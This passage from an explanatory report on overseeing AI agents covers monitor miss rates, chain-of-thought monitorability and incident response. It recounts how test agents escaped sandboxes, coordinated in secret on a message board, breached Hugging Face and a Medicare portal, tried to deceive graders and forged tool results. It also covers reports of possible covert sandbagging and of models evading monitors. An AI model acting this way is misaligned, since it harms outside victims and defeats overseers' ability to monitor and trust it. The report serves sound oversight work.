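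### How accurate are the monitors in use?

The developers' own results, all self-reported, are in the table. The first three rows are from the launch of auto mode in March 2026.

| Monitor | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auto mode | 10,000 real actions from employees' use of Claude Code | 0.4% false alarms |
| Anthropic, auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% missed |
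| Anthropic, auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data | 5.7% missed |
| Anthropic, auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers | 11% missed |
| Anthropic, auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an outside firm, after improvements to the monitor | 7% missed |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex reviewer, April 2026 | Real requests to act outside the sandbox | 0.9% refused |
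| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex reviewer, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% missed |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex reviewer, April 2026 | Synthetic attacks through malicious text that the agent reads | 0.7% missed, or 9.8% if deleting and altering data count |

The 17 per cent miss rate is the most relevant to ordinary use because it comes from real mistakes, but it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

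In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the reviewing model accepts a command that overwrites the project's history. In the glove order, "keep plenty in stock" could also be mistaken for permission to buy 400 boxes.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that concentrated on ambiguous instructions. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20 per cent). An AI model labelled the actions, with some human checking. BestHub notes that the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because the test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Still, a deployer whose users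 give vague instructions should expect more misses than Anthropic reports.

Auto mode stopped 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

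An outside firm that Anthropic commissioned made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through malicious text, and none succeeded with auto mode on. This result is weak evidence of how well the monitor works, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded on average when the models ran without it.

Neither company presents its monitor as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the Codex reviewer. The factory could reasonably let a monitor replace the approval of each order, but it should keep the €5,000 limit in the agent's credential, because that limit caps the loss from any single order the monitor wrongly allows.

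### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and a monitor can read this text, called a chain of thought. Suppose the workshop agent places four orders for 100 boxes each. It may have forgotten the earlier orders, or it may be trying to keep each order below a limit. The orders look the same either way, but the chain of thought might show which explanation is right.

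The written reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic therefore withholds the agent's text from auto mode's reviewing model, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A separate monitor can read the reasoning, and Anthropic considers the two complementary, since either the actions or the reasoning may look innocent when the other reveals a problem.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated that Astra's "monitorability", the extent to which a monitor can detect its misconduct, was lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The company had compared monitors that received only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Astra's reasoning gave monitors less evidence than Sol's, mainly because it was shorter and sometimes almost empty. Monitors that received both reasoning and actions also generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

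Monitors that saw only the agents' actions did better with Astra than with the other model, but the reasons were not always reassuring. In one test, both models secretly passed on the same confidential figures, and monitors caught Astra more often because it hid the figures less skilfully.

Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than Sol can. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among texts of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases and Sol in 16.1 per cent. This ability could make it easier for a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

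When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in secret, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert, which pages the security team. A specially designed monitor that received the whole run caught nearly every attempt. But OpenAI had built that monitor with little concern for false alarms, so a company that used it on 1 million actions a day could get far more than a thousand false alerts.

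These tests mostly measured what Astra can do when instructed to evade monitoring. Other tests suggest that it breaks rules less often than Sol. In the simulation of 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at level 3 and 73 of Sol's. These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that is harder to monitor also receives fewer flags.

The same problem affects tests of the monitors, since a model might deliberately perform badly in them. The AI publication Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting that it probably couldn't catch Astra doing this covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing it on safety-related tasks it dislikes.

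Future models' reasoning may be even harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of "looped Transformers" in Astra, a design that lets a model repeat internal calculations without putting them into words. They worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that changes to the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it warns that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less able to detect many kinds of misconduct. It is studying alternatives, such as monitoring a model's internal activity directly.

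A monitor's accuracy may change when the agent's model changes. A company that removed a cap because it could read the agent's reasoning should therefore restore the cap before switching to a new model, then test the monitor again.

### Thirty minutes to notify, thirty to decide

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. In August 2026, OpenAI published targets for responding to alerts, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and staff had not stopped them despite warnings. The monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is flagged. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

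Suppose the monitor flags a severe problem at 2:00 a.m. Staff should know by 2:30 and, if they are still unsure, pause the agents by 3:00. That hour doesn't include the time the agents were active before the monitor flagged the problem, and the agents may continue to cause harm until staff pause them.

OpenAI's rule that inconclusive evidence is a reason to stop is at least as important as the deadlines. Without it, a tired engineer might leave an expensive experiment running because the evidence is unclear. The targets still depend on people answering their pages, so OpenAI is also developing software that would end an evaluation if they don't respond promptly. The targets apply to OpenAI's internal work, not to customers' agents, and OpenAI has not published how often staff meet them.

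A company can meet such targets only if it has few urgent alerts. If each of the 1,009 alerts from the earlier example took 30 minutes to investigate, 21 people would have to be on duty day and night. One or two people could handle the 55 alerts left after the second review, as long as the alerts didn't all arrive at once. But if the software wrongly ranks a serious problem as minor, it pages nobody, so the 30-minute period for making a decision never starts.

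## Tracing an incident to its cause: the Hugging Face breach of 2026

When monitoring fails to stop an agent in time, someone has to work out what it did, who was behind it and why. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to discover that the intruders were its own agents.

OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test, without some of the safeguards in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the same test. We therefore can't use the breach to estimate how often agents in ordinary use do this. But both companies and a team of outside investigators have published evidence about the breach, so we can follow how it was traced to its cause.

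### Seven steps

Suppose a supplier notices that some program has logged in with a customer's stolen password and copied its price lists. Tracing the incident and dealing with it takes seven steps:

1. Stop the activity. The supplier blocks the password. Any deployer that suspects its own agent pauses it, along with its copies and sub-agents.
2. Preserve the records. Both sides copy their logs and files before anyone reinstalls a machine.
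3. Match the evidence. They compare times, network addresses, credentials and reference numbers.
4. Attribute the action. The match leads to a deployer, whose own log should lead to a particular running copy of the agent and its instructions.
5. Find the cause. Investigators ask why the agent did it and, separately, why nobody prevented it.
6. Report. The deployer informs the victim, anyone else whose accounts the agent used, and the authorities.
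7. Repair. The deployer undoes or pays for the damage, changes its controls and tests them before restarting the agent.

The order is only a guide. A victim should report an intrusion before it knows who is responsible, because a deployer may need that report to recognise its own agent. The first two steps can also conflict, since wiping a machine removes an intruder quickly but destroys evidence.

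### From a missing file to a message board

OpenAI's test agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They all installed software packages from one shared internal server. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required files from Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried to break into the package server to get online. The agent failed, but it left a file on the server.

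Four days later, an agent that lacked a file of protein data left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents were using the notes as a message board to share information that helped them reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

In June, OpenAI began training an experimental model meant to be highly persistent. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this model could benefit from the messages that earlier models had left.

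On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the package server. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

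The agents' traffic overloaded the server on 4 July, and it went down. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. This time OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It then started a rebuilt server, blocked the flaw the agents had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Just after midnight that night, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw and set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them for the others. Agents began extracting confidential data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July and were running their own commands there by the afternoon. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.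 Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

### Two halves of the evidence

According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion when its own software flagged suspicious activity. AI models then reconstructed the attack within hours by going through more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Commercial models had refused to help because the attack data triggered their safety controls, so the company used a freely available model on its own computers.

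Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but it didn't know whose system it was. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* noted that the company could not yet name the model or say whether the attacker had used a commercial service. A detailed record of the agents' actions was not enough to identify who had deployed them, partly because they had used other people's accounts.

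OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool reported unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server. Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

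On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. Three separate matches made coincidence unlikely, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility the next day.

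The server's name might have settled the question on 17 July if the two companies had compared their evidence. But OpenAI was asking as a possible victim and had no reason to offer its own logs unless it suspected its agents. A deployer that has recently caught its agents breaking out of a sandbox should probably search its records whenever it hears of an attack by an unknown agent.

Stopping all the agents took longer than identifying them. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the persistent model and related models, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

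### Failing to see and failing to act

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. These two failures need different remedies.

| Date | What staff could see | What they did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no intervention | Action |
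| 27 June | Agents scanning the network and exchanging messages | Investigated, but let the run continue | Action |
| 5 July | Agents in control of the package server | Replaced the server and closed the flaw, then resumed tests | Action, since the agents' cooperation remained unexplained |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert | Nothing | Detection |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | Speed |

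The restart on 7 July is the most instructive of these failures. OpenAI's own responders had found a message board on 27 June, but the company says the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about it or understand why the agents' communication mattered. As a result, they repaired the server and treated the problem as an ordinary security flaw.

Between 8 and 13 July, by contrast, OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning concentrated on programming agents that its employees used, and much less on research runs such as these tests. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring, and claims that the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

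OpenAI made that claim after studying the incident and improving its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. The claim also doesn't include how many false alarms the same system would have raised in the preceding weeks. A better test would be to run the monitor on several months of old records and have people who don't know when the incidents happened judge its alerts.

Even if the claim is right, a day's warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Staff had already received alerts 14 and six days before the breach. OpenAI's new rule that staff must pause an activity when the evidence is unclear could therefore matter more than the day's warning.

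### The outside investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They accepted no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

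Wijk and colleagues needed the models because nobody could read that much text in six days. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of this.

The investigators' check for missing evidence is worth copying. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. In the first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, they could find only a minority of these agents. OpenAI repeated the check, estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search. In the enlarged set, the investigators could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent.

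About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the persistent experimental model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why the agents did it

Many agents had received tasks that no one could solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

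Within hours, the agents on the board had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that the scoring software would also read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents spent most of their later work trying to deceive this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not installed any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

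OpenAI's report and an early account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, instead describe the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Some agents did seek solutions. The investigators had a model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scoring and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, but the investigators did not have time to check these results carefully.

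The right fix depends on the agents' motive. Protecting the answers better would not have deterred agents that already had them. Removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents report that a task is impossible, would address the problem more directly.

Unclear instructions don't explain the attack either. Wijk and colleagues report that agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, and Forlini (2026) criticises this omission in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

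OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the program and received a reward. During one of the training runs behind the persistent model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings in forbidden ways, and the information they shared with each other without permission became more serious.

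Many of the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and at least one refused to take part. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did. A deployer that runs many agents together can't assume that one will report the others.

### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents, covering 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how the company had handled the incident or whether its planned repairs would work. They could not run the persistent model, which OpenAI had locked away. They did not see OpenAI's report before it and their own were published on 26 August.

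OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text that Wijk and colleagues wrote. They say they disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in the future.

As a result, no outsider has explained why the run continued on 27 June. OpenAI's report covers that decision in one sentence.

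METR had asked for more in July. As The Decoder reports, it wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. METR says these researchers should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data, and that they should assess whether the developer's fixes address the cause. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

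A company that grants access voluntarily will probably not include records of its own managers' decisions, but a public authority can demand more. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach in late August, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents.

### Forged results in the transcripts

The investigators also found that agents had falsified some of the evidence by forging tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. These transcripts showed an agent running one command, but the result had come from something else. In one trial, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents hoped to use this to make an improperly obtained answer look legitimate.

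OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts to manipulate these records that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Taken literally, the two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the forged results were in transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

Neither report settles the matter, but the most likely explanation is that they refer to different kinds of falsification. An agent can change an entry after the log has stored it, or it can forge a tool's result before the result reaches the log. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent succeeded in changing a stored entry. If an agent forges a result, the log accurately stores a false result, so OpenAI could correctly say that nobody had altered the log. But anyone who relied on that entry would be wrong about what the agent had done. Another possibility is that OpenAI's monitors use a separate record that the forgery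 didn't reach.

A hash chain would have missed these forgeries, but a second record outside the agents' control, like the one Dai and colleagues tested, might have exposed them. The agents also revealed what they were doing by writing openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scoring software. As far as the investigators could tell, they did not try to falsify that reasoning.

The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in forgery, and they could have missed more skilful ones. They also considered it unlikely, but not impossible, that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, by which time agents had broken into much more of the company's infrastructure. Evidence from the victim is therefore valuable, because forging a transcript doesn't change the records on Hugging Face's servers.

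### The Medicare portal

Tracing another incident took much longer. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly serves older people. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the agents gained access. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August on the Hugging Face breach doesn't mention Medicare.

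Discovery took at least six weeks, compared with nine days for the Hugging Face breach, where the company's announcement and records helped OpenAI make the connection. Half of the evidence can be lost during a delay that long. If a service provider keeps its logs for 30 days, its record of an access on 18 June is gone by 18 July, before the deployer knows to ask for it.

After its discovery, OpenAI took at least ten more days to notify the government. Better monitoring can't fix this failure to report. Unless a law or contract sets a deadline, the deployer decides how long the victim has to wait.

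### A broken limit and an unused warning

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had relied on a hard cap that barred the agents from the internet. The cap failed because the sandboxes needed a package server and the server's software had flaws. OpenAI was running the test to measure how well its models could exploit flaws, so it had reason to expect that they might find some in their own sandbox.

It responded with stricter limits as well as more monitoring. It initially blocked all outbound connections from these sandboxes and later removed the package server from them. Axios reports that it also paused some work on its models. It plans to use several independent barriers, so that one flaw is no longer enough to escape a sandbox.

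Limits on the number of agents and how long they run could have helped even after the isolation failed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Those it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

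If that suspicion is right, ending the runs weakened the attack even though nobody at OpenAI knew about it. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were misusing the server, but the on-call responders only gave advice, and OpenAI's report doesn't say whose duty it was to stop the run. Under the new arrangements, the people who receive an alert are allowed to end the experiment themselves. They also need the power to keep it switched off until someone has explained what the agents were doing, because closing one flaw on 6 July kept the agents off the internet for only two days.

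## Agents that do not identify themselves

Hugging Face had a detailed record of what its intruders did but couldn't tell whose agents they were. OpenAI didn't know the agents were there, so it had not planned to hide them. In ordinary use, though, the people who run an agent either decide whether it identifies itself or never think about it.

Suppose three unidentified agents visit a parts supplier's website. One belongs to a fraudster and collects names for false invoices. Another belongs to a price-comparison company, which expects the supplier to block the agent or charge for access if it identifies itself. The third runs on the home computer of a retired engineer who installed free software to look for tractor parts and has never heard of agent identifiers.

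All three visitors look ordinary to the supplier, but they call for different responses. No scheme will persuade the fraudster to identify himself honestly. The comparison company will identify its agent if that costs less than hiding it, and the engineer would identify his if his software did it for him.

### What developers disclose

Much of the evidence on disclosure comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), which covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells users or other parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only seven have a published, stable name and a published list of the internet addresses they use, which websites can check. Six resemble a person's browser, and one, ChatGPT agent, signs its requests. Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like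 a human".

These figures come from public documents rather than tests of the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose themselves without their developers having documented it. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The figures also count products, not running agents. If ChatGPT agent had more users than the other 29 combined, most of the agents in use could be signing their requests.

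The Index covers only finished products that people can use without programming skills, so it leaves out agents such as one an engineer builds at home. Not every company that fails to disclose has something to hide. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally leave disclosure to the business, and a factory that sets up a sales agent on one may never notice that it could choose whether to disclose.

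### Cloudflare's count of undeclared requests

Websites often have a financial reason to turn agents away. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, points out that publishers can't earn money from automated visitors through advertising or subscriptions. It wants the law to require agents to identify themselves. An operator might prefer that its agent stay unidentified, because publishers can more easily block or charge an agent they recognize.

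In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of avoiding such blocks. Cloudflare helps websites manage automated visitors and handles around 20 per cent of global web traffic, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had listed, used a file on each to ask all bots to stay away, and then asked Perplexity's service questions about the sites. It concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity used undeclared ones that resembled an ordinary browser. Cloudflare reports that ChatGPT's crawler read the file and stopped in the same test.

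sysdesign-wiki's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) summarises Cloudflare's measurements. Each day, Cloudflare saw 3 to 6 million undeclared requests that it attributed to Perplexity and 20 to 25 million declared ones, so between 11 and 23 per cent were undeclared. The count covers one company in one summer, and it comes from a firm that sells protection against bots. Cloudflare could also count only the undeclared traffic it managed to recognise. The figures therefore can't tell us what share of all agents hide.

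Perplexity disputed the attribution and called the analysis technically flawed, according to Slashdot's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare's Accusations of 'Stealth' AI Scraping Are Based On Embarrassing Errors*. It also argued that its agents fetch a page only when a person asks for something specific, unlike crawlers that copy the web in bulk. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* presents this distinction as the central point of Perplexity's case. It is a reasonable argument for letting such agents in, but not for leaving them unnamed, because an agent acting for a user can still identify the company that runs it.

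### Amazon and the shopping assistant

Perplexity's dispute with Amazon concerns Comet, a Perplexity browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders at the customer's request. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

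Amazon's public statement compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which tell restaurants who they are, and Storyboard18 reports Amazon's position that Perplexity could continue if it identified the agent. But Amazon also said it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet altogether, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). If Amazon meant to enforce that request, it would mainly have used an identifier to block the agent. Perplexity claims that Amazon's real concern is its advertising, which agents "don't have eyeballs" to see, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

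Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered Amazon's refusal decisive, even if customers had allowed the assistant to use their accounts.

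The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges regarded the assistant as a tool, so in their view the customer who used it was the one "accessing" Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They ruled only on the meaning of "access" in these laws, on the evidence before them, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds. Amazon asked the court to restore the ban, but it refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit went back to the district court.

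The assistant places these orders through the customer's account, so Amazon knows which customer to contact if one goes wrong. But Amazon can't tell whether the customer or the software placed an order, so it can't apply special limits to agents or notice if one version of Comet is making the same mistake in a thousand accounts.

The ruling also means that some of the legal consequences of not identifying an agent can fall on someone who didn't make that decision. Perplexity decides whether Comet gives its name, but under these laws the customer is the one who accesses the store. In a footnote, the judges left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, so Amazon could close a shopper's account over a setting that the shopper didn't choose and may not know about. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, adds that a software company that does more to help its users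 could still become the legally responsible party, but that nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

The blog Educated Guesswork distinguishes three issues in Amazon's complaint: security flaws in Comet that could harm users, the loss of Amazon's personalised shopping experience, and Comet's presenting itself as the Chrome browser. If Comet had identified itself honestly, that would have resolved only the third issue.

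### When hiding pays

A shop's policy affects whether agents identify themselves. Suppose the price-comparison company earns 50 cents on each order its agent places, and the shop detects and blocks 20 per cent of the attempts by agents that hide. Hiding then earns the company 40 cents per attempt on average. If the shop admits identified agents for a fee per order, the company earns 50 cents minus that fee, so it will identify its agent if the fee is below 10 cents.

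If the shop instead refuses every identified agent, an agent gains nothing by identifying itself and is better off hiding, even if the shop catches 99 attempts out of 100. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost reputation can change this, but the refusal still punishes companies that are honest about their agents. To learn which visitors are agents, a shop has to offer identified agents a benefit, such as reliable access or a faster interface.

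### Five per cent of agents, 84 per cent of the harm

An identification scheme can miss most of the harm even if nearly every operator joins. Suppose, for example, that 950,000 of 1 million agents identify themselves. If 0.01 per cent of the identified agents and 1 per cent of the others each cause one harm, the unidentified agents cause 500 of the 595 harms. These harm rates are invented because nobody has measured them.

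- 950,000 identified agents × 0.01% = 95 harms
- 50,000 unidentified agents × 1% = 500 harms

The unidentified agents cause 500 of the 595 harms, or 84 per cent. If better monitoring halved the harm from identified agents, it would prevent only about 48 harms, or 8 per cent of the total. A regulator who studied only the identified agents would conclude that one agent in 10,000 causes harm, when the true figure is about six times as high.

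The two rates differ because people who plan a fraud are unlikely to register their agents, not because an identifier makes an agent safer. The example also treats all harms as equal, which could understate the risk from identified agents. One identified agent at a large bank could do more damage than 500 small frauds. Even in the unidentified group, 99 of every 100 agents are harmless.

### Refusal by service providers

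Most agents need someone else's website, bank or programming interface to accomplish anything. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest using service providers to enforce visibility. For example, a bank could refuse agents without an identifier from a trusted deployer.

Refusing all unidentified agents is a hard cap. The bank sets their limit at zero in advance, and the limit applies to the retired engineer's agent even if it has paid his bills correctly for two years. A scheme like this can remove the cap for identified agents by keeping it for unidentified ones. In the invented example, refusing all 50,000 unidentified agents could prevent up to 500 harms, but it would also exclude 49,500 agents that would have done nothing wrong.

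The cap also depends on recognising agents that don't identify themselves. Suppose a shop has 1 million visitors a day, of whom 20,000 are undeclared agents. Its software detects 80 per cent of them and mistakes 1 per cent of the human visitors for agents. The shop would turn away 16,000 agents and 9,800 people, so 38 per cent of the visitors it refused would be human. Montti of Search Engine Journal reports a similar complaint from Perplexity, that Cloudflare's approach risks blocking legitimate services.

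Service providers can also encourage agents to identify themselves without refusing those that don't. They can offer an interface made for agents and require an identifier to use it. Chan and colleagues expect many operators to prefer such an interface because it is easier for agents to use than a website designed for people. This should work well for the comparison company, which wants reliable data, but the fraudster has no reason to switch to the new interface.

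Refusing service to an agent can help even when nobody knows who runs it. For example, an agent might publish an article insulting a volunteer who rejected its contribution to the free program he maintains. The volunteer can't ask an unknown operator to stop the agent or apologize, but the website hosting the article can limit the damage by taking the article down and suspending the account.

### Checks by compute providers

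A fraudster who runs 10,000 agents needs far more computing power than an engineer with one. If he rents it, the compute provider may notice. Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers could identify large deployments, determine whether they consist of agents, and ask the customer for proof of visibility measures.

Oversight by compute providers is best suited to large numbers of agents, so it could replace a blanket limit on how many a customer may run. A provider could allow 100 agents without questions and ask for proof above that. But it would not notice a single agent that steals a large sum, and it cannot see what runs on computers that customers own. It would also have to distinguish agents from other heavy users, such as film studios, and might learn a good deal about its customers' work in the process. Chan and colleagues warn that, because a handful of companies dominate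 the market, monitoring their users would amount to monitoring much of society. Attackers could also steal data collected by a provider with poor security.

People who run agent software at home may still depend on a large company for the model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their Index rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A company that hosts such a model can see the text that goes in and out, even if the supplier's website can't tell that an agent is visiting. But the company may not see the whole agent. Chan and colleagues note that a user might combine systems from several deployers, none of which looks significant enough by itself to justify monitoring.

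### Proof of a human for risky actions

A bank doesn't have to detect agents if it requires a person to confirm risky actions. For example, it could let customers or their software check a balance but require a person to confirm any transfer above €5,000. Banks already verify customers' identities under know-your-customer rules, and Chan and colleagues propose extending such checks to other high-risk services.

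This measure applies both to fraudsters and to people who have never heard of identifiers, but it is vulnerable to forgery. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could produce fake identity documents or use stolen ones, and that any test of humanity has to hold up as agents improve. A test that works today may therefore need replacing within a year or two.

The check can also reveal more than it needs to. A service doesn't need a person's name to confirm that someone is present, and Chan and colleagues suggest looking for ways to prove presence without disclosing identity. But with only such proof, the bank would not know whom to pursue if the transfer turned out to be fraudulent. And a person who confirms 50 transfers a day for an agent may soon stop reading them, like the testers who approved dangerous commands. Since confirmation takes time, a service should reserve it for actions that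 are both rare and risky.

### Lighter liability for those who comply

The law could treat operators more leniently if they adopt visibility measures, which would be an alternative to refusing agents without identifiers. Chan and colleagues compare this to US health privacy law, where following recognised security practices can reduce fines, and to a 2023 US proposal to shield companies that follow good cybersecurity practice from private lawsuits.

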